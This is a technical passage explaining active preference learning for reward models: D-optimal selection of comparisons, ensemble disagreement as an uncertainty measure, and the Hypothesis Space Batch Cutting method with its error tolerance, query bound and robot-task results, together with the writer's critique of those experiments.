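Each comparison adds one term to the matrix M, computed from ψ, the difference between the two responses' features, and p, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first response. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions where M is larger, and its volume is proportional to 1/√det(M). A D-optimal design picks the comparisons that maximize det(M).

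With fewer comparisons than dimensions, the determinant is zero because the answers don't constrain some directions. After 1,000 comparisons, for example, at least 3,096 of the 4,096 directions are still unconstrained. Keeping the ellipsoid finite in those directions requires a prior on the weights, which amounts to adding a small constant to the diagonal of M.

Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by

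1 + p(1 − p) s²

where s² is the current variance of the predicted reward difference. The rule therefore favours pairs whose outcome is open and whose reward difference the model is unsure of. If p = 0.5 but s² is only 0.1, the factor is 1.025. If p = 0.9 and s² = 4, it is 1.36, so the more lopsided pair is much more useful. If p = 0.99 and s² = 4, it falls to 1.04. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Two identical responses have s² = 0 and add nothing.

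Finding the best batch exactly would require searching a huge number of combinations. Shen and colleagues instead start with all candidates, calculate how much the determinant would change if each one's weight were slightly reduced, and keep those with the largest effect. This is fast, but two copies of the same pair get the same score, so the method may select both.

Unlike Bayesian REX, their program retrains the whole reward network after each batch. The ellipsoid used to select questions still doesn't represent uncertainty in the earlier layers, but retraining on the answers can change those layers. However, the network is small and takes a fixed embedding as input, so retraining can't recover information missing from that embedding.

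### How many labels active choice saves

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using embeddings from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and the method selected between 125 and 1,000 of these pairs. An existing reward model labelled the selected pairs in place of human annotators. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 new responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and how good the response it ranked highest was.

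The D-optimal methods learned more from the same number of labels than the others, and their results varied less between runs. Smaller batches also helped, because the program could update its estimate more often. Shen and colleagues report these gains as learning curves and don't convert them into a number of labels saved.

All the methods became more efficient when the program could compare responses to different prompts. Such comparisons are easy for a reward model that gives every response a score, but a person may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good poem. The improvement might therefore be smaller with human annotators.

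In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on simulated preferences. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched the performance of a conventional method that used 200,000. Their reward model has an ensemble of heads, each a small neural network, on top of a shared network. The differences between the heads represent uncertainty about the reward and guide the choice of responses to compare.

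But the tenfold saving can't all come from choosing better comparisons. The conventional method collects all its responses from the original language model, while the new one updates the model after every 64 comparisons and compares responses from the latest version. The new method also adds a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevents a collapse in performance that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online methods. The fair baseline for active choice is their online method without the ensemble, which generates 16 responses to each prompt and picks two at random for comparison. According to them, earlier work on active exploration achieved savings of two to five times, with a narrower range of prompts.

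The simulated annotator in this experiment was a reward model based on a larger language model, and the same simulator was used to evaluate the final results. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but this extrapolates beyond the 200,000 training prompts in their experiments.

Other work gives theoretical reasons to expect a benefit from active selection. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, 2024) proves that with actively chosen prompts, the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. With prompts chosen uniformly at random, the gap can stay constant. This must happen only in unfavourable problems, such as those where a few rare prompts matter a great deal, because random choice would also work if every prompt were equally informative. *Towards Optimality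 in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes several more adaptations of D-optimal design, including one that accounts for each annotator's expertise.

### When random questions do just as well

Whether actively chosen questions beat random ones can depend on the test set. In the Gaussian-process simulations, most randomly generated trajectories were dull: the car edged back and forth, or the robot arm missed the ball. Bıyık and colleagues warn that if the test set contains too many of these trajectories, random questions look as good as chosen ones, or even better. Random questions are also mostly about dull trajectories, so a model trained on them does well on such a test. They therefore selected test trajectories that differed from one another by at least a minimum amount. This is reasonable if rare behaviour matters as much as common behaviour, as it does for a car about to crash.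 For a chatbot that mostly gets ordinary requests, a random sample of its requests may be a fairer test.

The selection rule can also be at fault. Entropy sampling, a common rule, picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50 percent. In a two-dimensional illustration, Shen and colleagues found that it behaved much like random sampling. It ignores s², so it can't distinguish a pair that the model confidently predicts to be a near-tie from a pair that the model has no information about.

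### What ensemble disagreement measures

An ensemble can make this distinction without a covariance matrix. The program trains several reward models or heads from different random starting points, treats them as a small sample from the belief, and calculates information gain from their predictions. If ten heads all give A a 50 percent chance of being preferred, the gain is zero. If five give A a 90 percent chance and five give it 10 percent, the gain is 0.53 bits. The calculation needs the heads' probabilities or rewards, because a count of their predicted winners can be the same for weak and strong disagreement.

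A small ensemble gives only a rough measure of uncertainty. Even if ten heads were independent samples from a normal distribution, their spread would typically be off by about 24 percent. When the program picks the pair with the highest spread out of thousands, it will often pick one whose spread overestimates the uncertainty. Ten linear heads also differ in at most nine of the 4,096 directions. If a pair's feature difference is perpendicular to all nine, every head predicts the same reward difference for that pair, however little the answers so far have revealed about it.

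The more serious problem is that disagreement captures only part of the error. The expected squared error of a head, picked at random, is

squared error of the average + variance between the heads

The program can measure the second term but not the first. If the true reward difference is 0 and ten heads predict values between 1.9 and 2.1, all the predictions are wrong but they barely differ. This can easily happen when the heads are trained on the same answers and share an embedding. With the kernel above, a Gaussian process's uncertainty at least rises again far from the trajectories in its training data, whereas an ensemble's predictions are not guaranteed to diverge there.

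Disagreement can also be high where the average prediction is good. Bayesian REX, which samples its belief instead of training an ensemble, found this in Breakout. Its samples disagreed most about the best agent, whose high average prediction was right, and less about the idle agent, whose average was far too high. Disagreement is therefore a better guide to what the program should ask about than to how wrong its predictions are. The tenfold saving in Asghari and colleagues' work doesn't show how well disagreement tracks error either, because it reflects the language model's performance, not the accuracy of the heads' uncertainty.

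Training several complete networks avoids the shared embedding, but it multiplies the compute and storage required. Ten networks are also only ten points in the set of weights that fit the person's answers, and that set may consist of many separate pieces.

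## Cutting the parameter space of a neural-network reward

In 2025, Xie and colleagues introduced Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting (HSBC), which applies cuts to all the weights of a neural network, not only those in its last layer. Their networks map the robot's state, and in some tasks its action, to a reward between −1 and 1. Each has three hidden layers of 256 units, so even the smallest has more than 130,000 weights. A random walk is impractical with this many weights, so HSBC represents the feasible set with an ensemble of 16 networks, which it finds by optimisation.

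The method is also designed to tolerate wrong answers. As motivation, Xie and colleagues cite the B-Pref benchmark, in which a 10 percent error rate lowered performance by up to 20 percent. HSBC collects answers in batches and keeps parameters that contradict only a few answers in each batch, without trying to identify which answers are wrong.

### One round of the algorithm

1. The program looks for 16 networks that agree with enough of the answers in every earlier batch. In the first round there are no answers yet, so it uses 16 randomly initialised networks.

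2. It plans a trajectory in a simulator by trying out hundreds of action sequences and favouring those that score well under the average of the 16 rewards. Early in training, it adds random noise to half of its plans so that the robot also tries behaviour that the current rewards don't favour.

3. It cuts the trajectory into two or three segments and pairs them with segments from earlier trajectories. Each segment lasts 20 to 50 time steps, depending on the task.

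4. It checks how the 16 networks rank each pair, and asks the person only about pairs on which they disagree enough.

5. Once it has ten answers, it updates the feasible set and starts the next round.

The disagreement score in the fourth step is

4 × n(A) × n(B) / 16²

where n(A) is the number of networks that rank A first and n(B) is the number that rank B first. The score is 0 if all the networks agree and 1 if they split eight to eight. The program asks about a pair only if its score is above 0.75. A split of 12 to 4 scores exactly 0.75, so the program rejects it, while a split of 11 to 5 scores 0.86. At least five of the 16 networks must therefore contradict the majority.

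This rule would be a good filter if the networks were independent, uniform samples from the feasible set. A pair that splits the set evenly would then pass about 92 percent of the time, compared with only about 2 percent for a pair that splits it 90 to 10. Because the score only counts predicted winners, it doesn't reflect the strength of each network's preference, so the program may show a person pairs that are hard to tell apart.

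### Voting on each set of parameters

To update the feasible set, the program counts how many answers in the batch each θ agrees with. Xie and colleagues call this count the voting function, V(θ). A strict cut keeps only the parameters that agree with all ten answers, which is the same as making ten ordinary cuts in a row.

Under strict cuts, a single wrong answer removes the true reward, because its θ disagrees with that answer. Later correct answers cannot restore it, since each new feasible set lies inside the previous one. If a person has an independent 1 percent chance of answering each question wrongly, the true reward has a 37 percent chance of remaining after 100 answers and about a 0.004 percent chance of remaining after 1,000.

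HSBC avoids this by lowering the number of votes required. The designer chooses a conservativeness level γ, the largest share of answers in a batch that might be wrong, and the program keeps every θ with

V(θ) ≥ (1 − γ)N, rounded down

where N is the number of answers in the batch. With N = 10 and γ = 0.2, a θ needs eight votes. If at most two answers are wrong, the true θ agrees with at least eight, so it survives whichever two they are.

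The circle from the first section shows how this works with a batch of three. The true w is at 50 degrees. The person answers two questions correctly, and those answers allow −90 to 90 degrees and 0 to 180 degrees. She gets the third wrong, so her answer allows −135 to 45 degrees instead of the opposite half of the circle.

| Angle of w | Votes |
|---|---|
| −180° to −135° | 0 |
| −135° to −90° | 1 |
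| −90° to 0° | 2 |
| 0° to 45° | 3 |
| 45° to 90° | 2 |
| 90° to 180° | 1 |

A strict cut keeps only the arc from 0 to 45 degrees, which excludes the true w. If the program requires two votes, it keeps the true w, but the arc is four times as wide, from −90 to 90 degrees.

If ten questions each split the feasible set in half, independently of one another, they divide it into 1,024 regions of equal size, one for each possible series of answers. Tolerating errors means keeping more of these regions. The table shows how much of the set remains after the batch.

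| Errors allowed | Votes required | Share that survives | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.1% | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.5% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 17.2% | 2.5 |

With two errors allowed, the program needs more than twice as many batches to shrink the set by the same amount.

### When a batch contains too many errors

Xie and colleagues state that with conservative cuts the true reward survives "regardless of false human preference". This is true only if no batch contains more errors than γ allows. An average error rate of 20 percent doesn't ensure that limit, because chance puts more errors in some batches than in others.

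Suppose the person gets each question wrong with a probability of 20 percent, independently of the others. The chance of at most two errors in a batch of ten is

0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ + 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ = 0.68

About 32 percent of batches therefore exceed the limit. The chance that ten batches in a row stay within it is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2 percent. The experiments ran for 40 to 150 batches at this error rate, so if the errors were independent, they would almost certainly have deleted the true reward.

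The amount of information in the answers leads to the same conclusion. When errors are independent and occur 20 percent of the time, the answer to an evenly split question provides 0.28 bits on average, so ten answers provide 2.8 bits. A cut that gains 4.2 bits removes more of the parameter space than ten such answers can justify.

The experiments probably never tested this case. To simulate mistakes, Xie and colleagues flip "a random selection" of the labels in each batch. This most naturally means that they flip a fixed share, so a 20 percent error rate gives exactly two wrong answers in a batch of ten. The true reward would then always get exactly eight votes, and the guarantee would hold by construction.

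Larger batches would make the limit more realistic, because the share of errors varies less in them. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong. If they come in batches of ten, the program must allow seven errors per batch to have at least a 95 percent chance of keeping the true reward throughout. This rule is so loose that it gains less than one bit per 100 answers, even if every question splits the set evenly. With batches of 100, allowing 31 errors keeps the true reward with a probability of about 97 percent and gains about 13 bits per 100 answers. However, the program then has to choose 100 questions before it can learn from any of the answers.

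Real mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A person rarely confuses a robot that walks with one that falls over, but she may often misjudge two similar ways of walking. As the feasible set shrinks, the networks probably disagree mainly about close calls, so errors could become more common in later batches. But these errors do less damage, because even if they delete the exact true reward, they leave others that rank almost every pair as it does.

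### A bound on the number of questions

For error-free answers, Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed is at most on the order of

ζ × (d log ζ + log(log(1/ε) / δ)) × log(1/ε)

After this many comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feasible θ predicts the wrong preference for at most a fraction ε of pairs. Here d measures how flexible the reward model is, and ζ measures how hard it is to find useful questions.

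d is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of pairs for which the model can produce every possible pattern of answers. With two linear weights, two suitable pairs divide the circle into four arcs, one for each of the four patterns. Three pairs have eight possible patterns but divide the circle into at most six arcs, so the VC dimension is 2. For a linear reward, it equals the number of weights when the feature differences can point in any direction.

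ζ is the disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007. Take all the rewards that differ from the true one on at most a fraction ρ of pairs, and find the share of pairs on which at least two of these rewards disagree. ζ is the largest possible ratio of that share to ρ. On the circle, if the direction of ψ is random, rewards that are wrong on at most 10 percent of pairs lie within 18 degrees of the true w. Together they cover an arc of 36 degrees, and 20 percent of pairs have a boundary that crosses it, so ζ = 2.

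ζ can be much larger for a flexible model. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong rewards, and each differs from the true one on its own separate 0.1 percent of pairs. All of them are within ρ = 0.001 of the truth, yet together they disagree about every pair, so ζ is 1,000. Any question can rule out only one wrong reward, and choosing questions carefully is of little help.

The proof shows that each sufficiently large batch halves the share of pairs on which the feasible parameters disagree. Suppose that share is 40 percent on the circle, where ζ = 2. All feasible parameters agree with the true reward on the other 60 percent. The program draws a batch of random pairs from the disputed 40 percent and keeps only the parameters that get every answer right. If the batch is large enough, the remaining parameters are wrong on at most 1/(2ζ), or a quarter, of the disputed pairs, which is 10 percent of all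 pairs. Because ζ is 2, rewards this accurate can disagree on at most twice that share, or 20 percent of all pairs. The next batch reduces this to 10 percent, and so on, so the number of batches grows only with log(1/ε).

For randomly chosen pairs, the corresponding bound is on the order of d/ε. Reducing the error from 10 to 1 percent multiplies d/ε by ten but only doubles log(1/ε). Carefully chosen questions had the same advantage over random ones in the first section.

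The theorem bounds the error in predicting preferences, not the distance between the learned parameters and the true ones. This is the only sensible choice for a neural network, because very different weights can define the same reward.

Several assumptions separate the theorem from the program that Xie and colleagues tested:

- The proof needs a batch size of at least the order of ζ d log ζ. For networks like these, d is probably at least comparable to the number of weights, which means batches of 100,000 answers or more. The experiments used batches of ten and at most about 1,500 answers in total.
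- The pairs must be random draws from all those on which any two feasible parameters disagree. The program requires a substantial split in its ensemble, so it usually skips pairs that only a small part of the feasible set ranks differently.
- The distribution of pairs must stay fixed. In practice it changes as the robot plans with better rewards. This probably helps the robot, because it asks about the kind of behaviour it will actually produce, but the proof doesn't cover it.
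- Every surviving θ must match the whole batch. Conservative cuts drop this requirement, so the query bound doesn't apply to the version of the method that tolerates errors.

The last of these gaps can matter a lot. Suppose a wrong reward differs from the true one on 1 percent of the questions asked, and every answer is correct. Strict cuts have an even chance of removing it after about 70 answers. With batches of ten and two errors allowed per batch, removing it requires at least three contradictions in a single batch, and the chance of that reaches even only after about 61,000 answers. The program avoids most of this delay if it can find questions on which the remaining rewards disagree more often.

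The theorem therefore helps explain why choosing questions by disagreement can be efficient, but it doesn't predict how many answers a neural network will need.

### Finding feasible networks by optimisation

Rejection sampling would almost never produce a network that passes every vote. The program also cannot search with gradients, the slopes that show how to change each weight to improve a score. A small change in θ usually leaves V(θ) the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

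Xie and colleagues therefore replace each yes-or-no vote with a smooth one. If f is the amount by which a network's reward for the preferred trajectory exceeds its reward for the rejected one, the smooth vote is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, with α in place of β:

s(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αf))

The program adds up the smooth votes in a batch, subtracts the threshold ν(1 − γ)N, which can be adjusted through ν, and passes the result through a similar curve to get a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies these numbers over all batches to get a score that is high when θ passes every vote. The program then maximises this score from 16 starting points in parallel. After the first round, the starting points are the networks from the previous round.

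The usual Bradley-Terry loss instead takes the negative logarithm of the probability, and this loss keeps growing as the network contradicts an answer more strongly. A wrong answer can therefore keep influencing the network, however many correct answers disagree with it. A smooth vote can't fall below 0, so an answer that the network already strongly contradicts has little further influence. At f = −1 with α = 5, a small change in f affects the smooth vote about 150 times less than it affects the logarithm of the probability.

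This difference may explain much of the method's robustness in practice. The program can stop fitting an answer that conflicts with the others, even without the guarantee that each batch stays within its error limit. But it may also stop fitting a correct answer that the network's initial predictions strongly contradict, because the slope there is almost zero.

A network can score well on the smooth version of the vote but fail the exact one, so the program checks each network and discards those that fail. It then copies some of the remaining networks, adding a little random noise to the copies' weights, until it has 16 again. The noise can push a copy back outside the feasible set, and Xie and colleagues describe no further check afterward.

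The result is not a uniform sample of the feasible set. Hit-and-run samples regions in proportion to their volume, whereas an optimiser follows the gradient from its starting point. The smooth score also favours networks with clear reward differences. With α = 5, a network that agrees with all ten answers by a margin of 0.1 scores only 6.2, although its exact count is ten. The optimiser therefore tends to push networks away from the set's boundaries, near which much of the volume may lie.

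The procedure also doesn't show that the 16 networks cover the whole set. Even with uniform sampling, 16 draws would miss a region containing a tenth of the set about 19 percent of the time. The risk is greater here because the set may have many separate pieces and each search starts from an earlier network. Copying increases the risk further. If only one network survives the exact vote, the new ensemble consists of 16 near-identical copies that agree about almost everything. The program may then find few pairs worth asking about because the ensemble no longer includes alternatives that the answers haven't ruled out. The theorem doesn't account for this, since it assumes that the program knows the exact feasible set.

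When the program needs a single reward for planning, it averages the outputs of the 16 networks. This avoids the problem described in the first section with averaging parameters, because if every network gives A at least as much reward as B, so does their average. However, this only works reliably with strict cuts. Suppose three networks each agree with two of three answers by a margin of 0.1 and contradict the remaining one by 0.3, with each network contradicting a different answer. All three pass a vote that allows one error, but their average contradicts every answer by about 0.03.

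### Results on six robot tasks

Xie and colleagues tested HSBC on six simulated tasks. Three were swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, walking on two legs, and getting a humanoid body off the ground. In two others, a robot hand had to turn a cube or a bunny-shaped object to a target orientation. In the last, a four-legged Go2 robot had to stand on its back legs. A program answered all the questions instead of people, using a known reward and flipping some of its answers.

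The baseline is the reward-learning part of PEBBLE, a 2021 method that fits an ensemble of reward networks to all the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. Xie and colleagues gave both methods the same planner. The table shows average scores over five runs, measured with the true reward. Higher scores are better. The second column gives the score of a robot that plans with the true reward.

| Task | True reward | HSBC, no errors | Baseline, no errors | HSBC, 20% errors | Baseline, 20% errors |
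|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 148.6 | 137.8 | 143.3 | 130.7 | 52.3 |
| Walker | 472.9 | 459.4 | 444.4 | 447.1 | 401.8 |
| Humanoid | 210.1 | 134.7 | 107.0 | 117.9 | 84.2 |
| Hand with cube | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| Hand with bunny | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| Go2 | −31 | −44 | −62 | −76 | −101 |

Without errors, the baseline scored slightly higher than HSBC on Cartpole, at 143 against 138. Both methods' scores had a standard deviation of about 8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. HSBC had the higher average on the other five tasks.

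The difference was much larger when many answers were wrong. At an error rate of 30 percent, which Xie and colleagues tested only on the first three tasks, HSBC scored 417 on Walker, compared with 277 for the baseline. On Cartpole the scores were 111 and 43, and on Humanoid 107 and 69. HSBC's average was higher than the baseline's in every test that included errors.

On Go2 with 20 percent errors, the standard deviations were 22 and 18, so with five runs per method, a difference of 25 points is weak evidence. On Humanoid, HSBC scored higher with 10 percent errors (148) than with none (135), which shows how much the results can vary. Even without errors, it reached only about 64 percent of the score from planning with the true reward.

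The paper gives inconsistent error rates for the two hand tasks and Go2. The caption under their learning curves gives 10 percent, but the label on the curves and the results table give 20 percent. The list of settings also has separate values for error-free runs and runs with 20 percent errors, so the caption is almost certainly wrong.

According to the same list, the runs with errors used more answers. Cartpole used 500 answers (50 batches) without errors and 800 (80 batches) with 20 percent errors. The hand tasks went from 300 to 400 answers, Walker and Go2 from 800 to 1,200, and Humanoid from 1,000 to 1,500. The small drop in HSBC's scores therefore understates the effect of errors, because limiting the drop also took 33 to 60 percent more answers.

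The program also had less to learn in the hand tasks, because Xie and colleagues added to the learned reward a fixed term for keeping the fingers near the object. The baseline used the same setting, so comparing the two methods is still fair, but the scores don't show how well either would learn the whole reward from trajectory comparisons.

### What the comparison leaves open

Xie and colleagues set the allowed error rate γ to the true error rate in the main experiments, which a real designer wouldn't know. They therefore also tested Walker with 20 percent wrong answers and γ set to 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent. Performance fell considerably at γ = 0, but setting γ to 30 percent made little difference. Overestimating the error rate seems safer than ignoring it, at least on this task. A large overestimate would still waste answers, because each batch would remove less of the parameter space.

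Batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 questions gave similar results on Walker, again with 20 percent errors. We would expect this if each batch contained exactly 20 percent wrong answers, because the true reward would then survive every batch whatever its size. The test therefore gives little information about independent errors, where larger batches have an advantage.

A third test on Walker, with no errors, compared disagreement thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.75. Asking only about pairs with more disagreement led to faster learning. This supports the query rule but doesn't show whether another way of choosing questions, such as information gain, would have done better.

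The contribution of the voting itself is harder to determine because HSBC had 16 networks and the baseline had three, and a larger ensemble can improve both the choice of questions and the average reward. With three networks, any split vote scores 0.89, which passes the baseline's threshold of 0.8. A fairer test would have given both methods 16 networks. The drop at γ = 0 does suggest that the lower voting threshold matters, because that test changed only γ.

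The baseline also had no protection against wrong answers, which makes it a weak comparison at high error rates. Xie and colleagues object that recent methods that try to filter out wrong answers need prior knowledge or extra computation. They cite one such method, RIME (2024), but don't include it in their results. Their project page names two other baselines, PREF-BI and Disagreement Learning, but the paper's tables contain only the one based on PEBBLE. The experiments thus show that HSBC handles errors much better than a standard Bradley-Terry fit, but they don't show whether it beats other robust methods.

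Later work addresses the same problem for language models. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, 2025) also aims to prove robustness, and uses robust training to assess the human feedback itself. *Robust and Flexible Reward Modeling for LLM Alignment* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, develops an algorithm that learns rewards from datasets with corrupted annotations. It also searches automatically for inputs that expose flaws in a reward model, and trains the model on them. HSBC has no comparable step for finding mistakes that all 16 of its networks share.
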